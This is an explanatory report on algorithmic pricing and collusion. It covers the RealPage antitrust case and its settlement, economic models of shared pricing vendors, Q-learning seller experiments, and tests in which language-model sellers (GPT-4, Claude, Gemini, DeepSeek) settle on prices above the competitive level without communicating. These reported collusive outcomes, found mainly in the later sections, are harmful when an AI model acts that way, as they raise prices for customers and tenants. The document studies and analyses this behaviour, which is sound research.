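RealPage, a Texas company, sells revenue management software, which calculates every day what rent a landlord should ask for each apartment. Competing American landlords chose this software one by one, until RealPage was recommending rents at properties with about three million apartments. The company estimates that it has at least 80% of the market for such software.

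These programs combine machine-learned forecasts with fixed rules and are not language-model agents. But as with the rival shops whose pricing agents all run on one model, several competing operators get advice from a system built by one company.

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024. In January 2025, the department and ten states extended the suit to six large landlords.

### How the software set a rent, according to the complaint

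The amended complaint, printed in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), describes two closely related programs, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM). Its whole description is an allegation, though much of it quotes RealPage's documents and employees.

First, each landlord sent RealPage nightly data on the rents its tenants had agreed to pay, any discounts, the lease terms, and the number of people who had visited or applied. Tenants and rivals can't see most of this, because public listings show only asking rents. RealPage also drew similar data from its other products, which covered more than 16 million apartments, and made over 50,000 phone calls a month to landlords to collect more.

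RealPage then trained AIRM's forecasting models on millions of leases. It applied the same learned parameters to every client in the country, with a minor exception, and retrained the models three or four times a year.

Each night, the software forecast how many apartments of a given floor plan a building would lease, and recommended a different rent if actual leasing was off track. It could also recommend an increase when leasing was on track, if the highest and lowest rents at competing buildings had gone up. To set the size of a change, it used competitors' leases to estimate how many tenants the building would lose at each price. The software would not go below the lowest competing rent, and the highest was an upper limit that it could exceed.

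After the landlord set a rent for the floor plan, the software calculated a price for each apartment and lease length. It raised the price of leases that would end when many other apartments were due to become vacant, but never lowered the price of leases that would end when few were. RealPage strongly recommended a setting that made this step also use competitors' lease expiry dates. A landlord who rejected every rent the software recommended for a floor plan could therefore still charge rents that reflected rivals' private data.

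RealPage also made accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it. A property manager could accept many at once but had to justify each rejection in writing. A RealPage adviser reviewed the justification and could take a disagreement to the manager's superior. An auto-accept feature approved changes within set limits, which were 3% a day and 8% a week by default. For landlords who did not want the feature, RealPage trained its advisers to get it switched on with limits of 0%, so that later they would only have to argue for wider limits.

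RealPage has responded that customers accept its recommendations less than half the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*. The Department of Justice gives a similar figure, 40–50%, but this counts only final rents within 1% of the recommendation. More than 85% were within 5%. Neither figure establishes how much the software influenced rents. Rents change slowly, so a landlord who ignored the software might often have ended up within 5% of its advice anyway. On a $2,000 rent, 5% is $100 a month, more than the average effects researchers have estimated.

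### Allegation, admission and finding

The Justice Department alleges that RealPage and its landlord clients broke antitrust law by agreeing to share sensitive data and by agreeing to use software that aligned their rents. It also accuses RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

RealPage denies the allegations. Fortune (2024) quotes its statement that the claims were "devoid of merit" and that the suit made a scapegoat of technology that promotes competition. RealPage acknowledges that its software used customers' data, but says that the data were anonymous and aggregated and that landlords could not see one another's prices. This answers a charge of passing secrets from one landlord to another, but not the charge that the software acted on those secrets on the landlords' behalf.

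No court has found that RealPage or the landlords fixed rents. RealPage agreed to a judgment without a trial, and the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) rules out treating that agreement as evidence or an admission.

The complaint also alleges many direct contacts between landlords. In September 2020, for example, a director at the landlord Camden asked his counterpart at Greystar about rent increases for renewing tenants, and she told him how Greystar planned to approach pricing in the next quarter. At a RealPage user meeting in May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords told one another in the group chat what they were doing about renewals and discounts. One asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?" If these accounts are right, the case is not a clean example of coordination through software alone, because the landlords could have raised rents together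 by talking.

### Pooled data and a common rule

Two features of the software could raise rents even if no landlord ever spoke to another.

Pooled data is one way a shared pricing vendor can raise rents. A landlord with an empty apartment normally has to guess what rivals are really charging, and keeps its rent down for fear of losing a tenant to a cheaper building. If the software has data showing that nearby buildings are full and that their tenants have signed at higher rents, it can recommend an increase with little risk. In experiments by Keppo, Li and colleagues (*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, 2025), AI sellers likewise kept prices further above the competitive level when both had full access to market data.

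Landlords that use the same software also share a decision rule. When demand weakens, landlords that set rents independently react in different ways, and the first to cut its rent puts pressure on the rest. Landlords following one rule are more likely to hold or cut rents together. Suppose every building in a neighbourhood follows the software and the lowest rent is $1,900. If the software uses the lowest competing rent as a floor, it won't recommend less than $1,900, however many apartments are empty. Only a landlord that overrides the software or doesn't use it can lower that floor. The floor doesn't prevent increases, and a higher rent at one building becomes a reason to raise rents at others.

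This is an emergent dynamic. Testing the software on one building, with all other rents held constant, would show that it reacts sensibly to the market, but not that copies of the same rule were setting the other rents.

When a building had little lease history of its own, RealPage's software used leases from similar "surrogate" properties. Two competing buildings with the same surrogates would get similar demand estimates and so similar rents. According to the Department of Justice, one of the country's largest landlords used surrogates at more than 80% of its properties.

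### What a vendor would want the software to do

A shared vendor does not necessarily want high rents. In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, the economist Joseph Harrington (2022) studied a vendor whose software lets firms adjust prices to changes in demand. He concluded that the vendor would leave the average price at the competitive level but make prices respond more strongly to demand, raising the industry's profits and harming consumers.

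An example with two landlords shows why. If one charges p and the other p′, the first rents out a − 2p + p′ apartments. The strength of demand, a, is 4,200 in weak months and 4,800 in strong ones. Weak and strong months are equally common, so a averages 4,500. For simplicity, apartments cost nothing to run. If each landlord could observe a and set its own rent, both would charge a/3.

Now let a vendor set both rents at r + s(a − 4,500), where r is the average rent and s is how strongly the rent responds to demand. With V for the variance of a, each landlord's average profit is

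r(4,500 − r) + s(1 − s)V

A landlord that gives up the software while its rival keeps it can't observe a, so it has to charge one rent in all months. The best it can do is (4,500 + r)/4, which earns it (4,500 + r)²/8 on average. The most that the vendor can charge for the software is the difference between the two profits:

r(4,500 − r) + s(1 − s)V − (4,500 + r)²/8

This fee is highest when r = 1,500 and s = 1/2. The average rent is then the same as under competition, because a higher average would also help a landlord without the software, making the software worth less. Rents respond to demand as a monopolist's would, because the vendor takes into account that both rents will move together.

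| Monthly rent | Weak month | Strong month | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each landlord observes demand and sets its own rent | $1,400 | $1,600 | $1,500 |
| The vendor maximises its fee | $1,350 | $1,650 | $1,500 |
| The landlords act as a single monopolist | $2,100 | $2,400 | $2,250 |

The Justice Department's allegations go well beyond this theory. The vendor in Harrington's theory would cut rents sharply in a weak market, whereas RealPage allegedly promised landlords that they could "avoid the race to the bottom in down markets". A vendor would have reason to set the monopoly rents in the last row if it earned more when landlords as a group earned more, or if the landlords had agreed to adopt the software to stop competing. So it matters how rents behaved in downturns and whether average rents rose as more buildings adopted the software.

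### Estimates of the effect on rents

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim (2024) investigated both questions in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They worked out which property managers had adopted pricing software and combined this with data on apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Rents in buildings with the software rose more in booms and fell more in busts than rents in other buildings in the same market. Harrington's theory predicts this pattern, which also supports the innocent explanation that the software reacts faster to demand.

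However, they found that rents were higher where more buildings used the software. They then estimated a model of tenants' demand and compared two assumptions, that each user of the software maximised its own profit and that the users maximised their joint profit. The joint-profit assumption fitted the data better, and it implied that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent of the apartments concerned.

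The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a larger estimate in December 2024. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* put the average cost to tenants in buildings that used pricing algorithms at $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023. The Council built on Calder-Wang and Kim's approach, calculating how much higher rents would be if landlords with the software coordinated than if they competed. Because the estimate assumes coordination, it adds little evidence that landlords coordinated.

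RealPage denies that there was any harm. In a statement quoted by ProPublica, its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said the company's data practices reduced rents and vacancies and helped competition. The vacancy claim can in principle be checked, since software that only matches rents to demand should help fill buildings, while coordinated landlords would accept more empty apartments in return for higher rents. According to the Department of Justice, clients of RealPage's advisory service agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy. This shows that they were paying for revenue growth, but it doesn't show how rents changed.

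Calder-Wang and Kim's result is the best evidence of coordination here, but it is indirect. Landlords may adopt the software in markets where they already expect rents to rise, and the reliability of the comparison between the two assumptions depends on how accurate the demand model is. Rents alone also can't show whether coordination came from the software or from landlords talking to one another.

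### What the settlement changes

The Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. It contains no financial penalty, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes, but restricts the software in detail. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the main terms:

- When it calculates a rent, the software may no longer use private data from other owners' properties. A building with too little history may borrow data from another metropolitan area, but competing buildings may not borrow the same data.
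- RealPage may train its models on private data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from leases still in force.
- Landlords must set the limits for auto-accept themselves, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting recommendations or make it harder to refuse.
- The software must let rents go below the floor by as much as it lets them go above the ceiling.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can inspect the code. The terms last seven years, though the government can end them after four.

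The settlement restricts pooled data much more than it restricts the common pricing rule. The Justice Department objects to a common pricing model "powered by competitively sensitive, nonpublic data", and the settlement removes most of that data, but competing landlords may still take recommendations from the same models with the same learned parameters. Letting landlords choose their own limits should make their rents less uniform, unless they all keep similar settings.

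A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The state of North Carolina is not part of the settlement and was still pursuing its own case, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

Renters had also sued in a separate case in Tennessee, where the court gave final approval on 15 October 2026 to settlements worth $359,925,000. Reports differ on whether this ended the case. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes the lawsuit as settled. *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* (Realtid) reports that the money comes from 41 property companies and that the case against RealPage continues. The second account fits better with the court's order, which Strupp quotes as dismissing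 the claims against the "Settling Defendants". Those defendants deny any wrongdoing.

### When sharing software is illegal

American antitrust law generally allows competitors to charge the same price if each decides independently. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to identify an agreement. In hub-and-spoke coordination, competitors coordinate through a common partner instead of directly. The partner is the hub, its contracts with the competitors are the spokes, and the competitors' understanding with one another is the rim. When competitors share a vendor, the hub and spokes already exist, and the hard part for a plaintiff is proving the rim.

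In August 2025, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided *Gibson v. Cendyn*, in which hotel guests had sued several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that licensed pricing software from one company, Cendyn. By the time of the appeal, the guests no longer argued that the hotels had conspired with one another, only that each hotel's contract with Cendyn restrained trade. The court ruled against them, reasoning that competitors may independently buy the same software and that these hotels remained free to reject its recommendations.

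The guests did not claim on appeal that the software passed confidential data between hotels. The ruling therefore doesn't contradict the government's case against RealPage, in which shared data were central. But it suggests that rivals who use the same pricing rule are hard to challenge under federal law if they don't pool data or have an understanding with each other.

Two states have since gone further. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more parties that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to housing but is stricter. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that collects and analyses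 data from several owners or managers and recommends rents or lease terms, even if the data are public.

### The comparison with copies of one model

RealPage was well placed to test how its clients behaved as a group, because it had the algorithm, the data from every building and the list of which buildings competed. It could have raised one building's rent in a simulation and seen how its recommendations for the others changed. The results would have depended on guesses about how renters and landlords outside the system would respond, but RealPage already estimated renters' responses every night as part of its product.

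RealPage could change the recommendations for all its clients at once. The settlement gave it 180 days to retrain its models and alter the features in question. Authorities would have found it harder to impose such a change if thousands of landlords had each written their own software.

But a vendor will only correct what it regards as a fault. According to the Department of Justice, a RealPage executive compared neighbouring buildings that used YieldStar in 2020, found their trends "eerily similar", and took this as a sign that the software was lifting the whole market. The company was telling customers that "a rising tide raises all ships". If this account is right, RealPage noticed the group effect without a simulation and treated it as an advantage. The claim that a developer could test its own copies in advance assumes that the developer and the public would want the same result.

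The comparison is weaker for general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT because they aren't designed to pool one customer's private data to advise its competitors, the way RealPage's software allegedly did. Their developers would have to guess much of what RealPage had on file, including which customers compete, to simulate a market of rival shops.

The common rule is a closer parallel. Two shops whose agents run on one model may react alike to a fall in demand even if neither agent has private information about the other shop, although different instructions could make them react differently. The main remedy in the RealPage settlement would not help here, because there are no pooled data to remove. The developer could train the model to price more independently, but it would have to do so for all its customers, because it can't tell which of them are rivals.

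## Pricing algorithms that learn independently

RealPage's clients shared a vendor, and the complaint against them also describes pooled data and direct contact between landlords. Simulated sellers have reached high prices without any of these. In the best-known demonstration, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the sellers were small learning programs that could not send messages, had no instruction to collude and started with no knowledge of the market.

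These programs are far simpler than language-model agents. They run the same code with the same settings, but each learns separately from its own experience. Unlike copies of a language model, they share no learned weights.

### How a Q-learning seller chooses a price

The sellers use Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates by trial and error how much each possible action is worth. In the main experiment, two sellers each choose from 15 prices based on what both charged in the previous period. Each seller can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations and keeps an estimate for each price in each situation, or 3,375 in total. Each estimate includes the profit a price brings now and the profit that will follow, with each later period counting 5% less than the one before.

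After each period the seller corrects a single estimate, the one for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α is 0.15, and δ, the weight on the future, is 0.95. Suppose the seller's estimate for a price is 6.00. The seller charges that price, earns 0.30, and moves to a situation where the best estimate is 6.20. This outcome implies a value of 0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.19, so the seller raises its estimate to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.19, or about 6.03.

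The seller sometimes picks a price at random, because if it always charged the price with the highest estimate, it would never find out whether the others were better. The probability of a random choice falls from 100% at the start to 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. These random choices alone test each of the 3,375 entries about 20 times.

### The market and the collusion index

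In each period a customer buys from one of the two sellers or buys nothing. The products are similar but not identical, so a cheaper seller attracts more customers without taking all of them. With production costs of 1 per unit, seller 1's share of customers follows the logit formula:

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. The competitive benchmark is about 1.47, the price at which neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. At that price, each seller serves 47% of customers and earns 0.223 per period. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.337 on each.

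The collusion index measures where the sellers end up between these points:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for every combination of settings. The average index ranged from 70% to 90% across combinations and was 85% in the main experiment, equivalent to a profit of about 0.32 per seller. The average index fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

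The same prices give a lower figure if the index uses prices instead of profits. If both sellers charge 1.78, their price is 68% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, but their profit is 87% of the way, because profit rises little as the price nears the monopoly level. Studies that report about 0.67 on the price version have therefore found similar results to Calvano and colleagues.

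### The forced price cut

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the sellers may not have learned that undercutting would raise their profit. If both charge 1.78, each earns 0.323. If one cuts its price to about 1.61, it earns 0.355 in that period and its rival earns 0.230. Economists usually call high prices collusion only when something deters undercutting, typically the expectation that the rival will retaliate.

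Calvano and colleagues tested for retaliation by waiting until the sellers had settled on stable prices, then forcing one of them to undercut the other for a single period. Afterward, both followed what they had learned, and the rival cut its price too, to about 1.54 in the case where both had been charging 1.78. The two sellers then raised their prices back to the old level, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that undercut lost more in the price war than it had gained by undercutting.

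The sellers also priced close to the competitive level when they could not remember past prices, and the index fell to 16% when they gave little weight to future profit. Both changes should weaken collusion based on punishment, so these results support the view that the sellers had learned to punish.

If that view is right, the high price emerges from the interaction between the two sellers. Neither seller's table of estimates contains an agreement, and each seller has a reason to keep its price up only because of how the other reacts.

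### Slow learning

One objection is that the sellers learn too slowly for any real firm to wait for these results. With mid-range settings, they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning* calculates that this would take more than three years at 30 price changes an hour, the fastest rate Amazon's seller interface allowed.

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) conclude that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. They add that the simulated competitors all use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule outperforms that algorithm. Real firms would be unlikely to make all the same choices by accident, so they suspect that this would require an explicit cartel agreement.

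Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that slow learning is an open problem, but point out that the sellers start to raise prices long before they settle. Firms could also train their algorithms in simulations, where a session takes a few seconds of computing time. This helps only if what the algorithms learn carries over to real rivals. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained sellers with new partners, the index dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that is still tens of thousands of periods at real prices.

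It is also unclear how many firms use algorithms like these. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments on algorithmic collusion rely on Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices.

### Exploration and the learning rule

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) showed that high prices can arise even when sellers cannot punish each other. The sellers offered identical products, had no memory and cared only about current profit. Production cost 2 per unit, customers would pay up to 10, and competition should have pushed the price to just above 2. Sellers that learned only from the price they had charged settled at a median price of 8.34 across 100 runs, and never below 5.06.

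The two sellers got stuck at a high price because of how they explored. Their initial profit estimate for every price was higher than any profit that price could bring, so a seller that tried a price earned less than estimated and moved on to another. Eventually both sellers chose the same high price at the same time and shared the market. The resulting profit was higher than their estimates for all the other prices, so neither tried the slightly lower price that would have won every customer.

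Asker and colleagues then let the sellers calculate what every other price would have earned against the rival's price that period. All 100 runs ended at 2.13, after only about 105 periods. Sellers that knew only that a higher price never attracts more customers also ended at much lower prices, between 2.03 and 3.84. A real pricing tool would probably make at least that assumption.

However, when sellers took past prices and future profits into account, even those that calculated the current profit from every price ended up charging more than the competitive price, though much less than sellers that learned only from their own prices. Asker and colleagues attribute part of this gap above the competitive price to something like a threat of retaliation, but much of it remained when sellers could not react to past prices.

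In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and colleagues reply that Asker's sellers explored mechanically, by working through overestimated prices, and that sellers that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. When Asker and colleagues added random exploration, however, prices fell but stayed above competitive levels. According to Lee (2026) in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Abada and Lambin's *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023) also traces seemingly collusive prices to insufficient exploration.

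### Whether the price war is a punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reran the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers, then switched off learning to examine what each seller would do in all 225 situations. They reproduced the high prices and the price war. A forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

They then forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level instead. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival again cut its price, and prices then recovered in the same way. Deterring undercutting does not obviously require cutting prices in response to an increase. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same resting point, so prices would have returned to it after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found the same pattern in 92% of their sessions but interpreted it as a sign that the sellers reliably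 resume cooperation.

The hardest finding to reconcile with deterrence is that sellers could have profited by cheating in a less crude way than a one-period price cut followed by a return to normal. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible response to each partner's fixed behaviour, and it would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. The sellers missed this gain because they had never tried that response and had by then stopped experimenting.

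This conflicts with the results of Calvano and colleagues, who found both sellers playing a best response in about half of their sessions, with an average loss of only 0.2%. They concluded that even a clever opponent could hardly exploit the sellers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test considered only single departures from the usual price, while theirs allows a seller to keep deviating. Training also explains some of the gap. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano's were, the available gain was 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, so a larger comparison under the original training rules would be useful.

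Calvano and colleagues expect firms to quickly drop any algorithm that earns far less than the best available profit, so the size of this gain affects how long such prices could last. Until then, customers pay the same high price whether the threat of retaliation sustains it or the algorithms have failed to learn a more profitable strategy. Despite the criticism, the finding that separate learners can settle at high prices without communicating still holds, at least in simple markets and after long training together. It is much less certain that the threat of retaliation keeps those prices high.

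### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for such effects in a real market, German petrol stations. They did not know which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from how the stations set their prices. Lee reports that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. Asker and colleagues, citing a 2020 version of the study, put the increase at up to 38%.

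If margins rise only when both stations have pricing software, the algorithms may have learned to coordinate, as in Calvano's experiment, or the stations may share a vendor. Either would produce this pattern, because a single learner cannot coordinate with a rival that prices by hand, and a vendor's pricing rule can align two stations only if both are customers.

A change in a station's pricing may suggest that it bought software, but does not show who supplied the software, whether it learns, or whether it uses data from other clients. Keppo and colleagues take the finding to suggest that coordination may require similar algorithms, but this goes further than the evidence, since two stations that both use software may use quite different products. A change in pricing could also have another cause, such as a new manager, who might affect margins directly.

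To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know each station's vendor and the date it switched. They could then compare two-station markets where the rivals share a vendor with those where they don't. If margins rose only in the first group, a shared system would be the more likely cause. A similar rise in both groups would mean margins can increase without a shared vendor.

Software from a single vendor might learn separately at each station, or it might apply one set of learned parameters everywhere, as RealPage allegedly did. Only the vendor's records would establish which, but the timing of any rise in margins would offer some evidence. A ready-made common rule could raise margins soon after the second station adopted it, while algorithms that learn from each other's prices should need longer. A slow rise would still be ambiguous, because stations using a common rule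 might have come to trust its recommendations only gradually.

### Testing a seller without its rivals

A firm could easily test its own Q-learning seller before using it, but the result would depend on the partner it chose. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested their trained sellers against three kinds of opponent, with learning switched off, and measured the index on prices:

| Opponent | Average collusion index |
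|---|---|
| The partner it trained with | 0.67 |
| A seller trained the same way with someone else | 0.13 |
| Nine simple scripted sellers | 0.16 |

A firm that ran only the scripted tests would conclude that its seller was nearly competitive. All the trained sellers used the same algorithm and settings, so having the same design was not enough to keep prices high. High prices depended on a shared history. By contrast, the copies of Claude that chose the same branch name did so before they had any history.

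Low scores against unfamiliar algorithms are not very reassuring either, because sellers that keep learning after deployment can rebuild high prices with a new partner, as Calvano's did. To check for this, firms would need to continue the test with learning switched on, against the algorithm their rival actually uses, which the rival has no reason to share. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) tests Q-learning sellers, language models and another learning method against one another, and excludes partners that are identical or trained together. This removes one source of misleadingly high scores, but the choice of opponents is still a guess about the real market.

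Different kinds of algorithm may be less able to coordinate on high prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning seller, prices ended 2–8% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for two language models.

Someone with authority over the whole market is better placed than any seller to detect or limit collusion. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition agencies and courts could demand the algorithms of suspected firms and run them together in a simulation of their industry, which nobody could do with human managers. This weakens the claim that nobody can test a mixed group, although the agency would probably step in only after customers had paid the high prices. A marketplace may not need the sellers' algorithms, since Asker and colleagues cite work by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, who found that a platform can limit collusion between Q-learning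 sellers through the design of its marketplace.

### High prices without an agreement

When landlords share a vendor, prosecutors can examine its contracts, its data and what the landlords told one another, but separate algorithms that read public prices leave no comparable evidence. Calvano and colleagues stress that the sellers in their study left no trace of concerted action. California's new law on common pricing algorithms might not help, because it covers a method that two or more parties use, and firms with separate algorithms may have built or bought them independently.

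In *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (2020), Calvano, Harrington and colleagues called for a change of policy because algorithms could learn collusive pricing rules without any human knowing. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right that the sellers in these experiments keep prices high without an effective threat of punishment, a law against pricing rules that punish rivals would not cover them. A regulator could still monitor prices, but would have to decide when a high price is unlawful if the sellers have made no agreement.

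Den Boer and colleagues see less of a gap. They think firms would need a kind of agreement to get these results that can be prosecuted under existing cartel law. Their argument depends on the weaknesses of Q-learning, above all its need for long joint training, and would not apply to sellers that can recognise the benefits of a high price without that training.

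## Language-model sellers from one developer and from several

Language models need no joint training before they set prices, because they have already learned about markets from text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 compete in the market that Calvano and colleagues built for Q-learning sellers. After 300 periods the copies were charging well above the competitive price, whereas the Q-learning sellers needed about 850,000 periods to settle. Later experiments tested whether high prices persist when the sellers differ, and their results seem to conflict.

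### GPT-4 sellers and their instructions

Each GPT-4 seller was told to maximise long-run profit and given its own notes and a record of the last 100 periods. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a computer program. The sellers could communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instruction. One repeated that the seller should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both, but were clearly higher with the first, which brought profits close to the monopoly level. Sellers given the first instruction also said, when asked, that a lower price sells more, so a change of emphasis was enough to change the price.

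The sellers' notes about avoiding price wars may partly explain the high prices. Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early period, replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by about as much. Notes about avoiding price wars therefore contribute to high prices, but these effects are small, and replacing the notes also erased whatever else the seller had written.

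In another experiment, one seller had the first instruction and its rival had the second. Both still charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the second instruction charged less than its rival and earned more, so even two copies of one model can behave differently if their operators write different prompts.

### Four developers' models in one market

Lee used the same kind of market but with four sellers, running on models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Each model was the cheapest its developer offered, with reasoning set to the minimum. The sellers all had the same prompt, a shortened version of the one that had produced the higher prices with GPT-4, and could see the last 20 periods.

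Lee tested 11 market compositions: four in which every seller used the same model, six in which two sellers used one model and two used another, and one with a seller from every developer. Lee ran each composition 20 times for 200 periods and measured the results over the last 50. A run counted as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33, and each seller earns a profit of 0.0815 per period at that price. At the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.2011. The all-Gemini markets had an average collusion index of 0.72, which corresponds to a profit of 0.0815 + 0.72 × (0.2011 − 0.0815), or about 0.168 per seller. High prices are hard to sustain because a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others charge 2.05 raises its profit to 0.34.

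| All four sellers run on | Average index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |

Sharing a model is not enough to make sellers collude successfully. GPT's index is negative because its copies priced too high, not because they competed. In 14 of the 20 runs, their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that most customers bought nothing. The GPT sellers' plans included a rule to stay near the others' prices but no calculation of profit, so the group followed whichever seller had moved last. This dynamic is emergent, since a single seller with that rule would have nobody to follow.

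The opening prices, by contrast, have a common cause. In every run, every Gemini seller began at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, before seeing any rival's price.

In some Gemini markets the price never came down from 3.00, which the sellers described in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. At that price each seller earned 0.034, less than half the competitive profit. Lee writes that this happened in four runs, but also that sellers in 18 of the 20 Gemini runs earned substantially more than the competitive profit, so there can have been at most two such runs.

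### What mixing changed

If mixing models had no effect of its own, we might expect a mixed market to match the average of the same-model markets it combines. Lee makes this comparison for the index, and the table extends it to the average prices.

| Market | Expected index | Actual index | Expected price | Actual price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.10 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
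| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | 2.46 | 2.06 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | 2.27 | 1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 | 2.07 | 1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2.08 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Lee concludes that collusion depends on which models are present, and that mixing models does not in itself reduce it. All three markets that paired Gemini with another model had a higher index than expected. Lee attributes this to Gemini's high opening price and to how rarely Gemini and Claude sellers change their prices later. Both adjust their prices often during the first 30 periods. After that, Gemini sellers change theirs in only 8% of periods and Claude sellers in 3%, so the market tends to stay at whatever price it has reached.

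A high opening price can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek sellers opened at 2.74 on average, higher than Claude sellers did, and then undercut one another until prices were much lower. An experiment could isolate the effect of the opening price by forcing Gemini sellers to open at 2.50 and checking whether prices still stopped changing while they were high.

No mixed market had a higher average price than expected, which differs from the pattern in the index. The two measures can differ because profits are highest at the monopoly price of 2.05 and fall when prices go above it. Gemini's copies often priced above that level. When Claude sellers took two of the four places, more runs ended near the monopoly price, so the sellers earned more although the average price hardly changed. Mixing Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek therefore made little difference to customers, and the other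 mixtures gave them lower average prices than expected.

The statistical evidence on individual mixtures is also weak. Seven comparisons have a fair chance of producing at least one large difference by luck. After a standard correction for this, none of the seven differences in the index is significant in Lee's main test, although the drop in the four-model market is significant in a second test. The result for Gemini and GPT changed direction between two batches of ten runs, from 0.30 below expectation to 0.43 above.

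The finding about which markets settle is much firmer. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them. Markets that combined two of the other three models settled about as often as markets with only one of them, so having two models made no difference by itself. GPT sellers kept shifting their prices slightly towards their rivals' prices, the rivals responded, and the adjustments never ended. A single GPT seller among four seems to have been enough to keep most markets from settling.

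In the Gemini and DeepSeek market, Gemini sellers held prices up, but DeepSeek sellers gained more from the high prices. Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The six-cent difference attracted enough customers to give DeepSeek sellers an index of 0.87, compared with only 0.59 for Gemini sellers. The gap lasted because Gemini sellers rarely retaliated. After period 30, they lowered their own price in response to only 22% of new undercuts.

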